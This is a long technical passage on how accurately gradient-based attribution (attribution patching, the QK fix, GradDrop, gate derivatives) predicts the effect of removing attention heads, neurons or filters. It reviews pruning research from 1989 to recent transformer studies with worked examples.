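After normalisation, the changed stream reaches the queries, keys and values of later heads. Suppose a later head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 5 higher than the second's, giving the first a weight of 0.993. An earlier, gated head adds 8 to this gap, so without it the second token would lead by 3. Removing the earlier head cuts the first token's weight from 0.993 to 0.047, a fall of 0.946. The slope of the weight with respect to the gap is $0.993 \times 0.0067$. Multiplying this by 8 gives a first-order estimate of 0.053 for the fall, about 18 times too small.

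Here the gradient underestimates the effect because the later head's attention is saturated while the gated head is active. The gradient can also overestimate an effect, because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and the gated head may feed both. Edin and colleagues give an example in which a quantity of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, for a score of 180. Setting the quantity to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key as if each acted alone. If a gate $\xi$ multiplies the quantity, the score is $180\,\xi^2$, and its slope at $\xi = 1$ is 360.

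In practice the gated head supplies only part of each query and key. If it contributes $q$ to a query whose other part is $q_0$, and $k$ to a key whose other part is $k_0$, the score is $(q_0 + \xi q)(k_0 + \xi k)$. The slope then overstates the fall in the score by exactly $qk$, which is small if either contribution is small and zero if the head feeds only the query or only the key. GIM halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two such inputs, including where attention weights multiply values. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for a component that feeds one input more than the other.

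The main experimental evidence on saturation comes from Kramár and colleagues, who found two kinds of false negatives in attribution patching, one caused by saturated attention and the other by direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as separate components. Using one pair of prompts, with Barcelona and Spain in the first replaced by Beijing and China in the second, they patched every component in the open model Pythia-12B. They plotted each component's rank by measured effect against its rank by gradient estimate.

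Many components in the plot had large effects but low gradient ranks, and most of them were queries and keys. Patching many of these components also changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation were responsible. Kramár and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for this comparison, and it covers a single pair of prompts, so it is better evidence of where the misranking occurs than of how common it is.

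Their repair, which they call the QK fix, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the query.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine the contrasting query with the original keys, and apply the softmax to get the weights that the patch would produce.
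4. Subtract the original weights from these.
5. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

Keys are harder to correct, because patching one key changes the attention weights of every later token that attends to it. Recomputing those weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But when only one key changes, the weights on all the other tokens stay in the same proportions to each other, so they can be calculated from the old weights and the new weight on that one token. With this shortcut, the fix for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In the Pythia-12B comparison, the fix removed most of the false negatives among attention components.

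The QK fix changes only the estimates for queries and keys. The estimate for a head's output still uses the ordinary gradient, so gate derivatives stay the same. When saturated attention makes a gate derivative wrong, the saturation is in some later head, so recomputing the gated head's own softmax doesn't correct the error.

### Attention shared between similar tokens

Edin and colleagues describe a related problem that arises when several tokens carry the same information. In their example, a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. If one of the first two loses its score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays at 1. The weight moves to the third token, and the output drops to 0, only when both lose their scores.

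To see what this does to the gradient, let $\alpha_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, $r_j$ its score, $y$ the model's output score for a particular answer, and $g_j$ the derivative of $y$ with respect to $\alpha_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one token's score increases its weight and reduces all the others. If the tokens that hold most of the weight are equally useful, the differences $g_j - g_k$ among them are zero, and the only terms left involve tokens with tiny weights. So the gradient with respect to a score can be almost zero even when $g_j$ is large.

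But ablating that one score has almost no effect either, so the gradient and the single ablation agree. Edin and colleagues object to both. They compare the situation to a firing squad in which each soldier's shot is enough to kill, and they want an importance score that reflects the effect of changing several attention scores together.

An earlier head's gate often changes several scores together. Suppose the gated head raises the scores of both useful tokens from 0 to 5, while the third token's score stays at 0. The two useful tokens then share 99.7% of the attention, and removing the head lowers their combined share to two-thirds, a fall of 0.33. The gate derivative adds up the gradients for both scores, but each is tiny, so the predicted fall is only 0.017, about 20 times too small. The cause is ordinary saturation, with the two tokens together taking nearly all the weight from the third,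 rather than sharing between similar tokens, since both scores move at once.

GIM corrects the attention gradient by recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This means dividing all scores by a constant before applying the softmax, which spreads the weights out. With the temperature of 2 that Edin and colleagues use, the third token's weight in this example rises from 0.3% to 3.9%, and the products of weights in the gradient formula grow about elevenfold. The forward pass is unchanged.

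Edin and colleagues found shared attention, as they define it, in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. The number of cases depends on the thresholds they chose for selecting examples, so the counts show that the pattern is widespread but don't measure how much harm it does. In the selected cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, and the higher-temperature gradient tracked the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

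The temperature has limited theory behind it. Edin and colleagues developed the method empirically and picked the value using results from one model on two datasets. The temperature also seems to matter less than GIM's other changes. On a question-answering dataset with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they scored input words and measured how far the output fell without the highest-scoring ones. The full method scored 0.69. Without the temperature change it scored 0.68, without halving the gradients of products 0.45, and without frozen normalisation 0.36. The pattern was similar in most of their other tests. This suggests that normalisation and products distort gradients more than shared attention does, at least for input words and when the target is a joint ablation.

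The difference in target may matter a lot for single heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared GIM and the plain gradient with the effects of patching individual heads. GIM had the larger error on 12 of 13 tasks, although it did better than the plain gradient in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M.

### MLP activations and the final softmax

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix. Each number in the middle is a neuron. GELU, a common activation function, is close to zero for inputs well below zero and close to the input itself for inputs well above zero.

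The slope works well for a neuron that is firmly on. If a head supplies 2 of the neuron's input of 3, removing the head lowers the neuron's output by 2.15, and the slope predicts 2.02. But the slope can fail when a head switches a neuron off. Suppose the head lowers the neuron's input from 1 to $-3$. Removing it then raises the neuron's output by 0.85, from about zero to 0.84. Because GELU slopes very slightly downwards at $-3$, the gradient instead predicts a fall of 0.05, which is wrong in both size and sign.

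Kramár and colleagues propose the same kind of fix for MLPs as for attention. They estimate the change in the neuron's input, recompute the activation function exactly, and use the gradient only for the steps after it. They propose this for attribution patching on the connections between components. When they patch neurons themselves, they measure after the activation function, where the rest of the network is closer to linear.

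The last nonlinear steps are the final softmax and the logarithm in the loss, which together produce the flat loss on confident answers described earlier. Researchers can avoid both steps by measuring a raw output score instead. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that this reduced the relative error of the gradient estimate from 40.9% to 33.3% for a sample of neurons in Pythia-410M, with overlapping confidence intervals. The final softmax probably contributed to the error, but most of the error remained without it.

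### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

A head affects the output in two ways. Its vector reaches the final layer directly through the residual stream, and it also changes what later heads and MLPs write. Kramár and colleagues call these the direct and indirect effects. They can have opposite signs, for example when a later layer suppresses what an earlier head promotes.

Suppose that removing a head raises the loss by 1.00 through the direct route and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct part right but overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$. If it understates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.19. The cancellation is real, and a correct estimate would include it, but it leaves a total so small that a 10% error in the indirect part becomes a 90% error in the total.

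The gradient is a sum over all the routes from the head to the output. Each route passes through some set of later layers and skips the others, so with three later layers there are eight routes, including the direct one. To first order, the effects along these routes add up. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a similar rule in *Whose Effect Is It?* for patching different parts of a model's internal state, and point out that one part can have more effect than the whole if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

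The cancellation problem doesn't depend on the gated head's own softmax, so it applies fully to head outputs, unlike the saturation that the QK fix addresses. Any nonlinear step on an indirect route, including saturated attention in a later head, can introduce the small error that the cancellation magnifies.

To reduce it, Kramár and colleagues introduce a method called GradDrop, which works as follows:

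1. Choose one layer and set the gradient passing through that layer's contribution to the stream to zero. This removes every route that uses the layer.
2. Run a backward pass and compute the usual estimate for every component.
3. Repeat this for each layer in turn.
4. Take the absolute value of each estimate, add them up, and divide by the number of layers minus one.

The sum is divided by one less than the number of layers because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is dropped. Suppose the head above is in a 24-layer model and its whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The final score is $1.22/23$, or about 0.053. This is still below the true effect of 0.10, but it's five times the original estimate, which may be enough to put the head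 on a shortlist for direct measurement. The score is not an estimate of the effect's size, and it doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, or about half that if it reuses some intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of GradDrop and the QK fix AtP\*.

The evidence that cancellation causes false negatives in practice is weaker than the evidence for saturation, and it comes from MLP neurons. For the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. Two of the three had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, so later layers must have cancelled most of their direct effects. The third had no direct effect, so its ratio was 0. If cancellation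 explains that case too, it must have occurred between indirect routes.

For attention components on the same prompts, the QK fix produced most of the improvement and GradDrop added little. GradDrop also helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt often don't on another. They recommend the QK fix without GradDrop for attention components in that setting. A head importance score is an average over many examples, so severe cancellation on a few of them should have a limited effect on the score.

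### Curvature at the component or beyond it

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that repairs like these target the wrong source of error, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch and little comes from the nonlinearity at the patched component itself. As evidence, it reports that the curvature of the whole network is 2 to 66 times as large as that of a neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it.

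An attention head's output is proportional to its gate and is added to the residual stream. Both operations are linear, so any curvature with respect to the gate must come from later steps.

For neurons the comparison is less convincing. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $f$ its activation function and $M$ the output metric, regarded as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = f'(z)^2\,M'' + f''(z)\,M'$$

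The first term comes from the network beyond the neuron, and the second from the neuron's own activation function. The second term is $f''(z)$ multiplied by $M'$, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, but the paper compares the total with $f''(z)$ alone. Because $M'$ varies from neuron to neuron, the total could be almost uncorrelated with $f''(z)$ even if the activation function caused most of the error.

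Other results in the same paper suggest that the neuron's own activation function causes most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate was 35.2% for patches just before the activation function and 4.3% for patches just after it. The same later layers follow both patches, so if those layers caused most of the error, the two figures should be closer. The neurons with a 33.3% error on the raw output score were in the last of the model's 24 layers. Only their own activation function, the final normalisation and a matrix multiplication lie between them and that score, and a single neuron is usually too small a part of the residual stream for normalisation to cause such a large error.

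The paper also describes AtP\* as a correction based on local curvature, which doesn't match the original method. Its QK fix recomputes the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature, and GradDrop deals with routes through later layers. The false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found among queries and keys show that a large error can arise close to the patched component, and recomputing the softmax repairs most of them. A gate on a head's output has no such step next to it, so a better estimate has to account for the layers that follow.

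## How well did gate derivatives predict removal in earlier neural networks?

Gate derivatives were in use thirty years before they were applied to attention heads. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) attached a multiplier to each unit of a small neural network, where a unit is a single number computed from a weighted sum of other units. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it, which is the same as the ablation effect. Measuring relevance took a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it as the negative of the derivative of the error with respect to the multiplier, evaluated at 1. This is the signed first-order estimate of $\Delta_h$, with a unit in place of a head.

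### Squared error and the vanishing slope

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error, $(t-o)^2$, where $t$ is the target and $o$ the output. Its slope with respect to the output is $-2(t-o)$, which shrinks to zero as the network learns to match its targets. They therefore ran a separate backward pass for the relevance estimate, using the absolute error $|t-o|$, whose slope has size 1 however close the output is to the target.

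Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.95, and closing a unit's gate lowers the output linearly by 1. The squared error rises by 1.10, but its slope with the gate open predicts a rise of only 0.10. The absolute error rises by 1, as its slope predicts. If the output were 0.99, the squared error would rise by 1.02, but its slope would predict a rise of only 0.02.

Mozer and Smolensky showed the consequence on a task with a rule and an exception. The output should be on if inputs A and B are both on, or if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule, which by their count accounts for 15 of the 16 input patterns, and another learned the exception. Over 100 trained networks, the absolute-error estimate averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the averages were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit scored slightly higher. The network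 learns the exception last, and the larger error left on that one pattern outweighed the tiny errors on the others. Heads A and B in the earlier worked example switched order for the same reason. However, they give no measured relevance for these two units, so the judgment that the rule unit matters more rests on the count of patterns.

They do compare estimate and measurement for a network with four inputs, of which only A is needed:

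| Input | Correlation with the answer | Measured relevance | Gate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5.36 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The estimate ranks A first, but it is about 12 times too small and puts the other three inputs in the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, is only 0.4 here, even though pruning this network by the estimate would keep the right input. Rank correlations give a swap between two near-zero components the same weight as a swap between important ones.

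The shortfall for A probably arises because absolute error removes only one of two vanishing factors. The other remains because the function that squashes the output's weighted sum flattens near its ends, where the targets lie. Language models have the same problem. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, the absolute error $1-p$ has slope $-p(1-p)$ with respect to the margin, which is almost the same as the log loss's slope of $-(1-p)$ when $p$ is close to 1. Copying the 1989 switch to absolute error would therefore not help there, and the equivalent fix for a language model is to measure the margin itself.

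The estimate did work for pruning at this scale. Mozer and Smolensky used a task with seven input features that can be solved with only a suitable pair of them. They repeatedly removed the input with the lowest estimate and retrained the network. All 100 runs ended with a sufficient pair, compared with an expected 9.5% of runs under random removal.

### Second derivatives at a minimum

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, took the vanishing slope as a reason to abandon first derivatives altogether. They wanted to delete individual weights. Because training stops near a minimum of the mean error, they set the first-order term of the Taylor expansion to zero. They kept the second-order term, assumed that higher terms were negligible, and ignored interactions between weights. The predicted rise in error from deleting weight $u_k$, which they call its saliency, is then

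$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. A procedure much like an ordinary backward pass computes all these second derivatives at a similar cost.

Le Cun and colleagues tested their saliency formula on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits. They deleted parameters in order of saliency and compared the actual error with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, or roughly 30% of the parameters, and then diverged. They attribute the divergence to the interactions and higher-order terms that the formula neglects. Because they compared running totals, the test doesn't show how accurate the individual saliencies were.

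Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the interactions. They used the full matrix $H$ of second derivatives, known as the Hessian, and calculated how much the error would rise if weight $w_q$ went to zero and all the other weights then moved to compensate as well as they could:

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Suppose two weights have second derivatives of 1 and an interaction of 0.9, and the first, which has a value of 1, is deleted. The 1990 formula gives the deleted weight a saliency of 0.5, while the 1993 formula gives 0.095 because it also raises the second weight by 0.9, which offsets most of the error the deletion would add.

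The two formulas estimate different quantities. To second order, the error just after deleting a single weight from a network at a minimum rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{qq}w_q^2$, regardless of how the weights interact. Interactions matter once the other weights change too, through compensation, retraining or further deletions. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they examined, including a nine-weight network that computes XOR. Across different starting points for training, their method always deleted the correct weight from this network, while the 1990 method sometimes deleted a wrong one. In the case they illustrate, the network pruned by the 1990 method could not relearn the task.

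Ablating a head leaves all the other weights unchanged, so the 1990 question applies. However, a head's gate scales a block of weights together, so the second derivative with respect to the gate includes the interactions among those weights, which a sum of the separate saliencies $s_k$ omits.

### Why the absolute slope survives

The argument about the minimum applies to the mean slope over the training set. Suppose a model outputs its single weight as the prediction for every example. If three examples have targets of 1, 2 and 3, squared error is lowest when the weight is 2. The slopes on the three examples are then 2, 0 and −2, so their mean is zero but their mean absolute value is 4/3. A small change to the weight would still change the error on every example.

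The individual slopes are all zero if the model can fit every example exactly, as it could if all three targets were 2, so taking their absolute values doesn't help. Mozer and Smolensky changed the error measure to address this second problem.

Hassibi and Stork also used first derivatives of the network's output on individual examples, averaging products of these derivatives to approximate the Hessian.

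### Removing image filters one at a time

In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues returned to the first derivative, with absolute values, and checked it against the measured effects of removal. They studied image networks, in which each filter slides over the image and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. They took VGG-16, a 13-layer stack of such filters followed by a classifier, and trained it further to recognise 200 bird species. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps in turn and measured the map's importance as the absolute change in training loss. They made the same comparison on a flower dataset and with AlexNet, an older and smaller network, which they also tested on the large ImageNet collection.

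| Network and images | First-order score, within layers | First-order, all layers | First-order, all layers after normalising | Second-derivative score, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

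All values are Spearman correlations with measured importance, and the last column shows the 1990 saliency adapted to feature maps. When each layer's scores are divided by their $\ell_2$ norm, the first-order score has a higher correlation than the second-derivative score on the four smaller tasks but a clearly lower one on ImageNet.

Without that division, the first-order score ranks maps across layers very poorly, partly because of how it is defined. It averages activation times gradient over the positions in a map, whereas a gate derivative would sum them. VGG-16's maps shrink from 224 × 224 positions in the first layer to 14 × 14 in the last, so averaging instead of summing lowers the first layer's scores relative to the last layer's by a factor of 256. The poor raw correlations are therefore not a fair test of gate derivatives.

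For VGG-16 on birds, the within-layer correlation was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.90 in the second, fell to 0.54 in the eighth, and recovered to 0.77 in the last. If the correlation depended only on the number of nonlinear steps between a filter and the output, it would be lowest in the first layer. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025), which presents a pruning method, repeats a concern from other research that low first-order scores can hide real effects, especially in deeper layers. The VGG-16 results fit that pattern only up to the middle of the network.

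VGG-16 also fit the training images very closely. Its training loss was 0.0046, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.5% for the correct species. Slopes are small on such confident examples, but the predicted order within each layer was still reasonably accurate. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes were accurate too.

### Explicit gates in newer image networks

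The 2019 paper by Molchanov and colleagues credits Mozer with the idea of gating and puts an explicit gate on each filter. It defines importance as the squared change in the mean loss and estimates it by the squared gate derivative, averaged over batches. The comparison covers three networks trained on ImageNet, with a few thousand images to measure each removal:

| Network | Gate score, within layers | Gate score, all layers | 2016 score, all layers | Weight size, all layers |
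|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.287 | 0.587 |
| VGG-11 | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.472 | 0.300 |

These Spearman correlations need no normalisation by layer. For comparison, when the researchers repeated the measurements on test images instead of training images, the two sets correlated at 0.957. The 2016 score did badly on ResNet-101 even within layers (0.586), where map size can't be the reason.

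Molchanov and colleagues also report Pearson correlations above 0.92 for ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. Their conclusion that they can almost exactly predict the change in loss for every neuron is too strong, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive constant leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. Estimates that were all fifty times too small could still have a correlation of 1. For VGG-11, the Spearman correlation is 0.999 but the Pearson correlation is 0.798, so estimates can rank neurons almost perfectly and still match the relative sizes of the loss changes less well.

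The gate score may have ranked filters well because it indirectly measured the second-order damage that Le Cun and colleagues computed directly. Under the Fisher relation described earlier, the squared derivatives in a converged network are proportional to curvature. High correlations therefore don't show that the loss is nearly linear as a gate goes from 1 to 0.

### A gate in the wrong place

The gate score's most striking failure in the 2019 paper came from placing the gate before batch normalisation instead of after it. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. The researchers tested both placements in ResNet-18, a smaller network that they trained on tiny images. For the first filter layer in each block, the gate score had a Spearman correlation with measured importance of 0.955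 when the gate came after batch normalisation and 0.275 when it came before.

Batch normalisation undoes any change of scale. If the gate in front of it goes from 1 to 0.9, the map and its spread both shrink by a tenth, so dividing one by the other leaves the output unchanged. The same happens at 0.5 or 0.01, and the map's information disappears only at zero. The loss is therefore flat except at zero, and no derivative at 1, of any order, reflects the change there. Consistent with this, adding second-order terms raised the correlation only to 0.376.

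Batch normalisation, as well as convergence, may help explain why summing weight times gradient over a large group of parameters gave Molchanov and colleagues a poor score. When batch normalisation follows a filter, the sum over all the filter's weights is the derivative with respect to the filter's overall scale, which is zero at any stage of training.

For a head gate, this would be the limiting case of the earlier table of vector lengths, where the stream contains only the head's output. Most heads are near the other end of that table.

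### From filters to heads

Michel and colleagues call their head score equivalent to the 2016 criterion and adopt its layer-by-layer normalisation. The two scores differ only in the averaging over positions, which does not change the ranking if every head covers the same number of tokens. The original reason for normalising is therefore weaker in transformers whose layers all process the same tokens than in VGG-16, where the number of positions varies widely between layers.

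The lesson about gate placement applies directly to attention heads, as does the case for taking absolute values before averaging. The high correlations are less likely to carry over, because a head makes up much more of its layer than a filter does. One feature map in VGG-16 is between 1/64 and 1/512 of its layer, while a head has 6.25% of a layer's attention parameters in Michel and colleagues' translation model and about 8.3% in BERT. If a layer's output were divided evenly into 12 parts instead of 512, each part would be about 43 times as large, and the relative error would grow by the same factor if the gradient and curvature stayed the same.

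Residual connections weaken this comparison, since a head adds its output to a running sum that already holds the output of earlier layers. ResNet-101 also has such a sum, and the gate score's correlation stayed at 0.946 when Molchanov and colleagues included gates on it. But none of these image networks had attention layers. Their main activation function is linear on either side of zero, whereas a head's output passes through later query-key products and softmaxes.

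The pruning studies also mostly scored networks on the data they had just been trained to fit. Studies of language models usually examine a narrow behaviour, and the model is not at a minimum of the loss on those prompts. The mean gate derivative therefore need not be zero, so its signed value can be useful, whereas it would be nearly useless for a converged image network.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which prunes heads using Michel and colleagues' score, assumes that the first-order term typically outweighs the second-order term under standard normalisation. That may be true for a single example with a moderate slope, but the 1990 argument suggests the opposite for the mean loss on the training data. Averaging absolute slopes doesn't refute that argument, because $I_h$ then no longer estimates the change in mean loss.

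Even a score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each filter on its own might not identify the best filters to prune if the network is then retrained. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) compared the first-order scores of pruned parameters with final test accuracy and found a Kendall rank correlation of 0.046 (p = 0.39). The paper treats the positive sign as evidence against the score, since removing important parameters should lower accuracy. With a p-value that high, the result is better read as no detectable relationship.

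## Which score is the better guide when many heads are pruned together?

Pruning a model to make it smaller or faster means removing dozens of heads at once. The damage from removing a set of heads is generally not the sum of the damage from removing each one, so a score that predicts single removals well can still be a poor guide to which set to remove. In the best-known comparison, Michel and colleagues pruned two models in order of $I_h$ and again in order of each head's measured single-removal effect, and pruning by $I_h$ worked better.

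### One head, a whole layer, and a share of the model

One of the two models translates English into French and scores 36.05 BLEU with all its heads. The other is BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing encoder heads one at a time significantly changed the translation score for eight of them, and even those changes were small, ranging from a gain of 0.24 BLEU to a loss of 0.53.

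Michel and colleagues then removed all but one head in a layer and reported the result for the best remaining head. No BERT layer lost significant accuracy. Most layers of the translation model were also little affected, but the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which connects the translation to the source sentence, lost 13.56 BLEU. A conference reviewer objected that this was an oracle result, because the remaining head was chosen using the test scores. When the head was chosen on separate data, half of the translation layers and all of the BERT layers still showed no significant change.

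In its main experiment, "Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" sorted all the heads in a model by $I_h$ and removed 10% at a time, without retraining. Performance fell sharply once more than about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone. On other tasks, BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads for sentiment and 50% for grammar and paraphrase without noticeable harm. Removing more than 60% of the translation model's encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, but the model still scored about 30 BLEU with only a fifth of its encoder or decoder self-attention heads.

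The ranking became useful only after some training. In a smaller German-to-English model, the translation score after one or two epochs (passes through the training data) fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

### What the comparison with single removals can support

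The two pruning orders differed in several ways besides the score they used, so comparing them doesn't establish that the slope measures a head's importance better than removing the head does.

The two orders used different metrics, and only the single-removal order kept the sign of each effect, so it began by pruning the heads whose removal had raised the score. Most of the differences it ranked were also tiny, since 88 of the 96 encoder effects were not statistically significant. Removing a head raised BLEU at least slightly in 71 of the 96 cases, but the model is unlikely to have had 71 harmful heads.

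Michel and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head on the same test sets that they used to score the pruned models, but computed $I_h$ on older news articles for the translation model and on training data for BERT. This should have favoured the single-removal order, which makes the better pruning results from $I_h$ more impressive. Still, removing one head can raise the score by changing a handful of translations, and that gain may disappear once other heads are removed.

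Normalising the scores within each layer may matter most, because it makes the squares of a layer's $I_h$ scores add up to 1. In a layer with $n$ heads, the largest score must then be at least $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.25 for 16 heads and 0.29 for 12. Every layer has at least one head with a fairly high score, and pruning reaches that head late. The single-removal order, as described, did not protect a head in each layer this way and could remove all of a layer's heads early. Since one head is enough in most layers, this protection alone could explain much of the advantage of $I_h$.

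A cleaner test would rank heads by the mean absolute change in loss when each is removed, using the same examples and normalisation as for $I_h$. The two scores would then differ only in whether they come from a gradient or from actually removing the head. In the 2019 comparison, normalised $I_h$ gave the better pruning order in two models. This does not show that gradients predict the effect of removing a single head better than measuring that effect does, which would be impossible on the same examples and metric.

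### Interactions between heads

Let $S$ be the set of removed heads. Expanding the loss to second order around the intact network gives

$$\Delta_S \approx -\sum_{h\in S}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h\in S}\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h^2} + \sum_{\substack{h<k\\ h,k\in S}}\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_h\,\partial\xi_k}$$

The gate derivatives give the first sum. Removing each head on its own and measuring the effect captures the first two sums, plus each head's higher-order terms. Neither method captures the last sum, which contains the off-diagonal terms of the second-derivative matrix, one for each pair of removed heads.

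As more heads are pruned, the pairs among them soon outnumber the heads themselves. Pruning 40% of BERT's 144 heads removes about 58, which form 1,653 pairs. If removing each head added 0.001 to the loss on its own and each pair added another 0.0001, the heads would add 0.058 in total and the pairs 0.165.

For two heads there is also an exact formula:

$$\Delta_{\{1,2\}} = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\xi_1\,\partial\xi_2}\,d\xi_1\,d\xi_2$$

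The integral is positive when the heads can stand in for each other and negative when each needs the other.

The table below uses Michel and colleagues' published numbers to check for interactions between heads. For each encoder layer, it compares the sum of the effects of removing 15 heads individually with the measured effect of removing 15 together. The sum depends on which head is kept, so the table gives its full range.

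| Encoder layer | Sum of 15 single effects (BLEU) | Measured joint effect, best survivor (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 to 0.13 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 0.92 to 1.12 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.63 to 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.41 to 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 5 | −0.03 to 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.09 to 0.55 | −0.36 |

In five of the six layers, the joint result was worse than even the most pessimistic sum. Some of the gap may arise because BLEU is not a linear measure of quality, but heads that partly duplicate each other would be expected to produce a gap in this direction.

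An extreme case of duplication is a pair of heads whose joint performance is $\min(1,\ \xi_1+\xi_2)$, with a loss of 1 minus the performance. With both gates open, the sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so all first and second derivatives with respect to the gates are zero. Both single ablation effects are also zero, because either head alone gives full performance. Removing both heads raises the loss by 1, but the first- and second-order expansions predict no increase.

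Now suppose the performance is $\xi_1\xi_2$, as when one head prepares information that only the other uses. Each gate derivative predicts a drop of 1, and removing either head alone does lower performance by 1. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, half the sum of the single effects. The second-order expansion is exact here, since its pair term of $-1$ corrects the predicted drop from 2 to 1.

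*Self-Attention Attribution (2020)*, which also uses its scores to prune heads, averages the gradient while scaling all heads in a layer up together from zero. On that path, each head in the duplicate pair would have an average slope of 0.5, because the slope is 1 until both gates reach one half and 0 afterward. Scores that start from the intact network and change one gate at a time cannot reveal this kind of duplication.

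A poor predictor of single removals can even be the better pruning guide. Suppose head B is a backup for head A, and head C does something unrelated, so that the performance is $\max(\xi_A,\ 0.9\,\xi_B) + 0.2\,\xi_C$:

| Head | Gate estimate of the damage | Measured damage from single removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The gate estimate for head A is ten times too large, because B takes over when A is gone. But when two heads are pruned, following the gate estimates removes B and C, for a loss of 0.2, while following the measured effects removes A and B, for a loss of 1. The measured effects work better for other arrangements of heads, and both scores lead to bad choices for the duplicate pair. So even if Michel and colleagues had matched the metric, signs and normalisation, a better pruning order would not have shown that a score estimated single removals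 better.

### A larger model, and models that train again after pruning

Bansal and colleagues pruned OPT-66B in order of gradient score, removing 10% of the heads at a time. They ranked the heads separately for each of 14 tasks and for prompts with zero, one or five worked examples. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. Those roughly 3,200 heads form more than five million pairs, so interactions among low-scoring heads can't have done much net damage to accuracy on these tasks. When they also removed 20% of the feed-forward blocks, average accuracy without worked examples fell by 5 percentage points.

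On two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, accuracy without worked examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed. On another, it was low even before pruning, so it had little room to fall. They did not ablate heads one at a time, so they had no single-removal order to compare with the gradient order. They did rank the feed-forward blocks by the measured effect of removing each one, and accuracy dropped after 10–20% of the blocks were removed. But blocks and heads have different functions, so this contrast is weak evidence about the two kinds of score.

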